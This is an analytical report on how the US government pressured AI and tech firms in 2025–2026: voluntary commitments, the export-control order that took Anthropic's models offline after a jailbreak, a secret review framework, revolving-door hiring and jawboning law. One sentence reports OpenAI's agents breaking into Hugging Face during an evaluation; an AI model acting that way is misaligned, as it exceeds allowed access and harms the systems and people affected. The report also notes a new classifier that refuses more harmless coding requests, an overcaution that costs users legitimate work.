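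Foreign customers may object as well. Quartz suggests that allies could ask whether OpenAI or Anthropic can act independently when it is so close to its government, as Washington asked about Huawei. In August 2025, Intel warned investors that having the American government as a major shareholder could hurt its sales outside the United States, which had made up 76 percent of its revenue the previous year.

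## Voluntary government review of new AI models

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. Officials have gained influence over releases mostly by asking. In 2023 they asked AI companies for general promises, and by 2026 they were asking for access to unreleased models, limits on particular launches and safety measures by fixed dates. They called all of this voluntary, but when Anthropic turned down one request in June 2026, it received an order within hours.

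### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

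*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their commitments. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the White House document, and counted only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

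The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six best scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, each got at least 60 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the published version gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores reported beside it average 17.)

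A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Only one of the commitments, on public reporting, called for the companies to publish anything. Some high scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, although only eight of the 16 make models that produce them.

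The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company could score well for things it was already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's business practices better.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models.

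### Testing agreements and the June 2 order

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office but left the 2023 commitments in place. The Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and the administration became much more interested in seeing models before their public release.

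On May 5 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases but that the reviews could influence how and when models came out. Company sources quoted in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) said they were cooperating to get defensive tools to cybersecurity teams sooner and to avoid "more draconian steps" by the government. Polluters in Segerson and Miceli's model likewise accept voluntary agreements to avoid harsher rules. Such a rule was a real possibility for the AI companies, since Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of the president's order would have made review mandatory.

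The order that Trump signed on June 2 gave a group of agencies led by the NSA 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days officials had to design a voluntary scheme that would let a developer do three things:

- ask whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
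- choose those partners together with officials.

Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless warned that voluntary schemes tend to become the standard for everyone once most of an industry has joined. It also pointed out that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered, because the criteria are secret, and that the choice of trusted partners could give some companies an advantage over competitors.

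### The June 12 letter

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations to find and repair security flaws. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to block dangerous hacking tasks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

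Relations were already poor, and the Pentagon dispute was only one reason. About two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. This was apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including this company. Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when officials asked. The company named in press reports denies any link to China. Even before Fable came out, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

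Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

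Officials spent the early hours of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unexplained "national security threat". Amodei and other Anthropic executives argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. The deadline passed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

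Export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The letter therefore covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone worldwide.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had no sign before the ultimatum that officials considered Fable's export a security threat. An official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Both accounts could be honest if the morning's conversations were about fixing a fault and nobody mentioned export law until the afternoon.

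Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday, June 16, without an agreement. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress" (Fortune, 2026) and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable stayed offline until Anthropic restored it on July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models.

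### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

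Lawyers doubt that either power covers what Lutnick did, for three main reasons:

1. Commerce had never before controlled an AI model itself. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights.
2. Anthropic's customers send requests to a model on its servers and never receive the model's files. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised companies that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill that would let the department control remote access, which suggests that it lacks the power now, although legislators sometimes introduce bills just to settle a doubt.
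3. The regulation on military intelligence is about particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreign person, including citizens of American allies.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI also questioned whether the letter was constitutional, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. He told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

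The purpose of export controls supports the government's argument better than their wording does. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give some factual support to concerns about foreign intelligence services. Reddie, who directs a security research laboratory at Berkeley, observes that people abroad can now use a powerful capability without possessing the technology. If so, a law that covers only the files will miss much of the danger. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not show that Commerce already had the power.

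No court had ruled on the question when Lutnick withdrew the requirement. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the letter, but the withdrawal made most of the suit moot. After the Pentagon's ban in February, Anthropic had needed almost four weeks to get a temporary court order. In June it complied and negotiated, and got its models back in under three weeks. It had also just filed to go public, so a long fight with its best product offline would have been very expensive.

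### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable also now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) the company also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both;
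- to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly;
- to set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale of jailbreak severity, which the two sides had lacked in June. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily someone could find the technique.

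The new classifier probably did little for security. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, thought the researchers had asked only what people defending a system would normally ask. Anthropic ran the tests and chose the expert, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the tests. The government gained more from the four commitments, since they cover future models.

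### The government's case

Anthropic had warned for months that models like Mythos were too good at hacking to release publicly. Two days after the company released one with safeguards, officials learned that another company's researchers had bypassed them. Officials could not know within a day whether this was a minor gap or the first of many, and hundreds of millions of people could use the model. A pause would cost Anthropic some revenue, but leaving the model available might have let someone attack a bank or a power grid. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

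Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global reported. Asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the technical case for the letter was weak, though CAISI may not have finished its tests by June 12.

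The case for a pause was reasonable, but the letter was a poor way to get one. It barred foreigners from using Fable but not Americans, although an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as easily. A ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to the earlier worry about China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the order. Lutnick may also have used export controls because they were the quickest legal power available. When access returned, he wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which did not make clear why the order had targeted foreigners.

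### OpenAI's limited launch

On June 26, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a process for later releases.

OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product for two weeks. In the bargaining model, the letter to Anthropic showed every developer how large the loss from punishment (L) could be and raised their estimates of the chance of punishment (p). "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the episode told Axios.

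Kessler said much the same thing to Congress when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that the department has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer skips the June process, and that companies now understand this. Commerce's export powers predate the order and are legally separate from it, but a company deciding whether to join the voluntary review has to consider both.

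### The unpublished August framework

At the start of July, officials were negotiating release standards with the companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. The White House finished its review scheme by the August 1 deadline and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4. It refused to publish the scheme. Officials would not disclose who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

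Outsiders know about the scheme through leaks, which Nolan (2026) collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The scheme reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, while it stays in a secure environment with detailed access logs. The developer's own staff may have limited use of it during that time.

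That last term could matter more than the delay. Leading developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments long before customers see them, so limiting staff access would slow the developers' research. It would also be the first of these requests to cover a developer's internal use of a model, which outsiders usually cannot see.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, appear to be outside the scheme. This exclusion could help smaller developers by sparing them a review, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that the government has checked. It also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

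Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable AI rules, objected that only technology companies knew what was in a rulebook meant to protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On September 10 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had not done so.

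Keeping the test secret is defensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold. That argument does not apply to the review procedure. Publishing who reviews a model, how long reviewers have and what happens if they object would not help attackers, and it would show smaller companies what to prepare for.

### The Joint Commitment

In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Other developers disclosed similar incidents. On September 29 Trump met the heads of the leading companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models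 from hacking into systems, outside audits, and an independent board committee to review each company's progress.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse.

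*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability and regulation would reduce the risks, because companies racing each other make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences. Pascal's argument is strongest where safety work would delay a product. Hiring an auditor costs a leading developer almost nothing, but fixing the problems an audit finds could delay a release by months.

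The September document had no dates. On December 3 the signatories agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of his deputies there is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

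| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

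The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The meeting does at least make failure easier to see, because it will be clear whether a company has an auditor on January 1.

### How to tell whether a request worked

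The clearest evidence that a request changed a company's conduct is a dropped plan, such as OpenAI's open launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable until it was ordered to, so the shutdown shows the effect of compulsion. Its four later commitments are harder to classify. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have made some of the commitments anyway, but it announced them on the day it got its models back.

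The 2023 commitments and the May testing agreements provide no such evidence. Developers were already testing their own models in 2023, and companies that let CAISI examine a model do not usually publish the findings or say whether they changed anything in response. The August scheme has the same problem. Outsiders could judge its effect if each developer published the date it submitted a model, the date it released it and any change that officials had requested. If a developer skipped the review and Commerce left it alone, other developers would also have reason to believe that the scheme is voluntary.

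Microsoft and Amazon offer a comparison with the six signatories of the Joint Commitment, because they signed the 2023 commitments but not this one. If they also hire outside auditors this winter, the Joint Commitment probably made little difference to who gets audited. The comparison is rough because both companies depend heavily on models from the developers that signed.

Wang and colleagues recommended that any future commitments be precise, suit the kind of company making them, and let the public verify them. The December deadlines are more precise than anything in the 2023 document, but they suit Nvidia less well because it mainly sells chips. They are weakest on public verification. A company could meet the December 31 deadline by hiring an auditor that never gets access to its unreleased models, and outsiders wouldn't know unless the company published the auditor's terms. The most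 useful terms to publish would be what the auditor may examine, whether it can release its findings, and whether the company can dismiss it for an unfavorable finding.

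## Staff, security clearances and board seats

Few people understand both advanced AI and the threats that worry intelligence agencies, so the government and the companies compete to hire them. Some have worked for both, and a few work for both at once. Each side can influence the other through these people without a contract or a licence. Outsiders find this influence hard to detect, because an official who favours a future employer may make the same decision, and give the same reasons, as one who honestly agrees with that company.

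### Secrets inside a company

People with security clearances may see only the classified information they need for their work. Companies need clearances too, and can get one only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors them. The most senior manager must hold a personal clearance, but the board can formally exclude most other directors from classified matters. The excluded directors then oversee the company without knowing everything it does for the government.

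A case at Yahoo suggests how few people may decide whether a company helps the government. In October 2016 Menn reported for Reuters that Yahoo had secretly written software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and the general counsel had agreed to this, partly because they expected to lose if they fought. They did not tell the security team, which found the software within weeks and at first suspected hackers. The head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading.

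Yahoo was reportedly obeying a classified legal demand, so the episode is not an example of informal leverage. It does suggest that two executives could commit a company with hundreds of millions of users to complying without the security team knowing. Secrecy rules may have stopped Mayer from telling the team, or she may have preferred not to.

### SentinelOne and Chris Krebs

In April 2025 President Trump used clearances against a company because of one of its employees. Chris Krebs had run the federal agency that protects civilian networks, and Trump fired him in 2020 after he refused to endorse the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election. Krebs later joined SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. In a White House memorandum of April 9, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance and to suspend, pending review,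 the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne". In the same document he accused Krebs of coercing social media companies.

The direct harm to SentinelOne was small. Fewer than 10 of its roughly 2,800 employees held clearances, and the company expected no material effect on its business, according to its *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025). It also promised to cooperate with the review. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum, telling colleagues, "This is my fight, not the company's," SecurityWeek reported. He insisted that the decision was his alone. The memorandum almost certainly prompted him to leave, but there is no evidence that SentinelOne asked him to.

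The wording applied to more than SentinelOne, because any company that hired Krebs would become an entity associated with him. In the bargaining model, Trump had attached the loss L to Krebs himself, so each new employer would face it. L would be very large for a company like Palantir, which does a lot of classified work.

Clearances are also good leverage because they are hard to get back. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said the usual process is a security review, a written statement of reasons and a chance to reply. He thought it odd to remove clearances by presidential order. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally defer to the executive on who gets one. But in 2025 federal judges struck down four orders against law firms, which included suspending their lawyers' clearances, and the government appealed.

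Other cybersecurity companies mostly kept quiet about the order, according to Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025). Many of them sell to the government, so fear is a plausible explanation, but companies often avoid commenting on a competitor's troubles anyway.

### Microsoft and Lisa Monaco

In March 2025 Trump revoked the security clearance of Lisa Monaco, who had been deputy attorney general under Biden. She became Microsoft's president of global affairs in the middle of that year. On September 26 Trump called on Microsoft to fire her and cited the revocation as a reason, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Calls for Microsoft to Fire Former Biden Aide Lisa Monaco* (2025). He also mentioned Microsoft's "major contracts" with the government, The Stack reported.

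Microsoft did not comment, whereas Intel had publicly defended its chief executive within hours of a similar demand and then gave the government a stake in the company. Monaco still had her job more than seven months later, when Microsoft's *Digital Sovereignty in Practice* (2026) listed her as the main speaker at an event in Berlin.

Microsoft had good reasons to keep Monaco. Much of her work was in Europe, where the company was promising governments that it would protect their data from American politics. Firing her at the president's request would have made that promise hard to believe. Because the demand was public, everyone would have known why she had gone, whereas a private request would have been easier to grant. Trump had also presented the demand as his opinion, not an order.

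The Krebs and Monaco cases differ in more than company size, so they don't establish that large companies can keep an unpopular employee and small ones cannot. Trump acted against SentinelOne's staff, while Microsoft faced only words. Krebs also wanted to fight the president publicly, which would have been awkward for any employer.

### Foreign staff

Officials have had more success pressing companies over foreign employees. In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Americans with security clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge their work. Three days later Defense Secretary Hegseth said that foreign engineers should never have access to the department's systems, and Microsoft announced the same day that it would stop using engineers in China for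 this work.

Microsoft changed an established practice before anyone ordered it to, which is strong evidence of outside pressure, though the bad publicity alone might have prompted the change. The demand was easier to justify than the one about Monaco because it concerned people working on the Pentagon's own systems.

The June 2026 export letter went much further, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees wherever they worked in the company. Visas are another lever. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The Secretary of Homeland Security may exempt a whole company if its hiring is in the national interest. Officials can therefore grant or refuse a valuable favour one company at a time, though this does not show that anyone has traded such a favour for something.

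### Former NSA directors on company boards

In September 2020 Amazon appointed Keith Alexander, who led the NSA from 2005 to 2014, to its board. The company cited his public policy experience and said his role would not overlap with the management of its cloud business, according to GovCon Wire (2020). GeekWire noted that Amazon was in court at the time over the Pentagon's decision to give Microsoft a $10 billion cloud contract.

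Later contract decisions looked good for Amazon. The Pentagon cancelled Microsoft's contract in 2021 and later split a replacement among four companies, including Amazon. Also in 2021, the NSA chose Amazon for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft protested, and the Government Accountability Office found part of the NSA's evaluation unreasonable, but the NSA chose Amazon again in 2022.

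None of this shows that Alexander helped. He had left the NSA seven years before the award, and Amazon had been building the CIA's cloud since 2013. Microsoft also won a share of the Pentagon's replacement contract without him. His influence inside Amazon is better documented, since he once chaired the board committee that oversees its cybersecurity and data protection policies. In April 2026 he told the company that he would not stand for re-election, and GeekWire reported that Amazon gave no reason.

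OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as NSA director. OpenAI (2024) said he would help protect its computers and model weights from attackers, and put him on the board's safety and security committee. Edward Snowden told people never to trust OpenAI again (Roytburg, 2024). Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military policy, treated the appointment as an example of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies that deal with it.

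OpenAI's stated reason for appointing Nakasone is believable, because foreign intelligence services have an interest in stealing model weights and few people know more about those services than a former NSA director. OpenAI won one of the Pentagon's AI awards a year later, but so did Google, Anthropic and xAI, so it probably did not need Nakasone to get one. Any effect he has on how OpenAI responds to NSA requests would matter more, but outsiders cannot see it.

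### Company people in government

Movement in the other direction has had at least one visible effect. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI adviser in 2025 while continuing to work at his investment firm. He sold some holdings and received ethics waivers for others. He had left the post by May 2026, when he made the phone call that preceded the cancellation of the AI order's signing and the cut in the government's early access. Others may have raised the same objections, but few revolving-door cases have both a known call and a change that followed it.

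Sacks was one of several people Trump chose from the technology industry for government jobs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. In 2025 Trump nominated Michael Obadal, an employee of the weapons maker Anduril, to the second most senior civilian job in the Army.

Dan Driscoll, formerly the Army's most senior civilian, has since gone to OpenAI. He resigned as Army secretary in September 2026 after reports of tension with Hegseth, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI hires former US Army secretary for national security role*. On November 2 OpenAI announced that he would advise it on national security and explain to its staff what military customers need. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security work for government, had been chief of staff to Driscoll's predecessor, according to her Aspen Security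 Forum biography. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg (2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*) that Driscoll's job could raise conflicts of interest.

Federal law generally bars a former senior official from lobbying their old department for a year. It does not stop them from advising a new employer on how to win that department's business.

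### Executives in uniform

On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a new Reserve unit, and they kept their jobs. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had recently left OpenAI.

An Army spokesman promised firewalls between the officers' military and company roles, and expected them to advise on broad subjects such as recruiting technical staff, not on large purchases, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025). He said the Army had often brought in such people during wars. At the time, Meta and Anduril were jointly competing for an Army headset contract.

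A year later, when Driscoll commissioned three more executives, the Army credited the first four with influencing its analysis of munitions supplies, its investment in government arms factories and its "foundational strategies" for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) does not specify who advised on what. A strategy for autonomous systems comes well before any purchase, so the advice may have complied with the wording of the spokesman's promise. But the strategy also shapes what the Army will later want to buy, and Palantir sells military software.

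Within two months of Sankar's commission, the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The timing is weak evidence of favouritism, because the agreement combined 75 existing contracts and officials must have started work on it before he was commissioned. Publishing each officer's projects and recusals (the matters they must stay out of) would let outsiders check for favouritism.

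### Advisory councils

Companies can also get advice from former officials without giving them authority. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary, and Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. Six months later Hegseth moved to exclude the company. The members may have helped privately, for example when Anthropic's relations with the White House improved in April, but they could not protect it from a defense secretary who wanted to punish it.

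### Expertise or capture

Defenders of these arrangements point out that the government needs people who have built AI to buy or test it sensibly, and that companies can't protect themselves from foreign spies without people who have studied those spies. Critics fear capture, in which one side comes to serve the other's interests. An agency might go easy on a company its officials hope to join, or a company might treat an agency's requests as reasonable because former agency staff now run its security.

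Some studies outside AI can separate these explanations. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compared large American companies before and after the Republicans won Congress in 1994. After the election, companies whose directors had Republican connections gained federal contracts, while those with Democratic connections lost them. The election had not changed what any director knew, so the result suggests that access mattered. The study controlled for industry, but companies with Republican connections may still have sold more of what Republicans wanted to buy.

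Lobbying shows a similar pattern. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator fell by about 24 percent when that senator left office. The lobbyists had lost a contact but none of their knowledge, which suggests that clients were paying partly for access. Expertise could still explain much of the remaining 76 percent.

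Officials may also change their behaviour before they leave. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. Researchers could test this because patent examiners make thousands of similar decisions. Officials make too few decisions about frontier AI models for anyone to run the same test on them yet.

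If access matters as much as the first two studies suggest, a careful company will hire from both parties. According to Governance Intelligence, Microsoft did so in 2025, when it gave a new role to a trade official from Trump's first term around the time it hired Monaco.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can deprive the government of the expertise it was looking for. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI while remaining a senior adviser at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He had led alignment research at OpenAI before helping the government test models. Financial News (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies were recruiting such people to influence regulation. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed that he would stay out of all OpenAI matters at the centre and all model evaluations. That removes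 the obvious conflict, but it also keeps one of the centre's most experienced testers from testing models. The recusal also doesn't protect the centre's tests from the president's influence. The White House had informally asked officials at the centre, by then renamed, to report to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

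## Private requests, public threats and the courts

Officials can ask a company for something even when they have no contract, licence or job to offer. In 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks the day after a Senate committee's staff called. These requests usually concern material that other people have put on the company's service, such as a post, a video or an app. Companies grant them easily because the people who put the material there lose more than the company does.

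In the bargaining model, officials need very little pressure to get a company to comply. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing one app would cost a company $10,000 and that an angry government could cost it $1 billion. Removal is cheaper if the company thinks the chance of punishment for refusing is above one in 100,000. The company does not have to count the developer's loss, which may be an entire business.

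Officials can also ask a social media platform to remove a post without hinting at punishment. Platforms' own rules ban much lawful material, so an official may only need to point out a post that seems to break those rules. The platform then makes its own decision, and even its staff may not know whether they would have removed the post without the message.

American courts let officials persuade a company to remove speech but not coerce it into doing so. In most jawboning cases, officials press a company to silence somebody else. Anthropic's free speech claim against the Pentagon differs because Anthropic accused officials of punishing its own speech.

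### Bantam Books and the four factors

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable books. It sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor, Max Silverstein, stopped selling the listed books and returned his unsold copies.

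Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for them 8 to 1. The justices looked past the commission's polite wording, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore a public officer's thinly veiled threats. The publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to distributors. They could also prove why their books had disappeared, because Silverstein testified that he had complied to avoid a possible court case.

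Appeals courts later worked out four factors for telling a threat from an argument. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* quotes the version used by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York:

1. the official's choice of words and tone;
2. whether the official has regulatory power over the company;
3. whether the company saw the message as a threat;
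4. whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, which the court thought perhaps the most important.

Judges don't decide a case on any single factor. In the bargaining model's terms, they use the factors together to estimate whether an official raised the company's expected loss from refusing (pL).

### NRA v. Vullo

The Supreme Court approved this approach in 2024, in a case about insurance. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she sent those companies letters urging them to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group. The NRA also alleged that she privately told Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped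 insuring gun groups.

Vullo had a lawful reason to investigate, because some NRA-branded policies broke New York law. The Second Circuit considered each of her acts separately and found ordinary regulation and government speech. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), holding that judges must consider the acts together. It also held that an official may criticize a group and punish real violations but may not use her power to make companies drop the group because of its views.

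The justices had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true, because Vullo had asked the courts to dismiss the case before any trial. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) notes that the NRA would still have had to prove them. It never got the chance, because in 2025 the Second Circuit dismissed the claim under qualified immunity, a rule that protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The NRA had won unanimously on the principle but could not collect damages from Vullo. Later officials will find that defence harder to use, since courts can now count *Vullo* among the earlier cases.

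### Murthy v. Missouri and the problem of proof

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court decided a much larger dispute without ruling on coercion. Two states and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials over their contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections. White House staff had urged platforms to do more against vaccine misinformation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had pointed out example posts. Lower courts ordered officials to stop coercing or significantly encouraging platforms to remove lawful posts.

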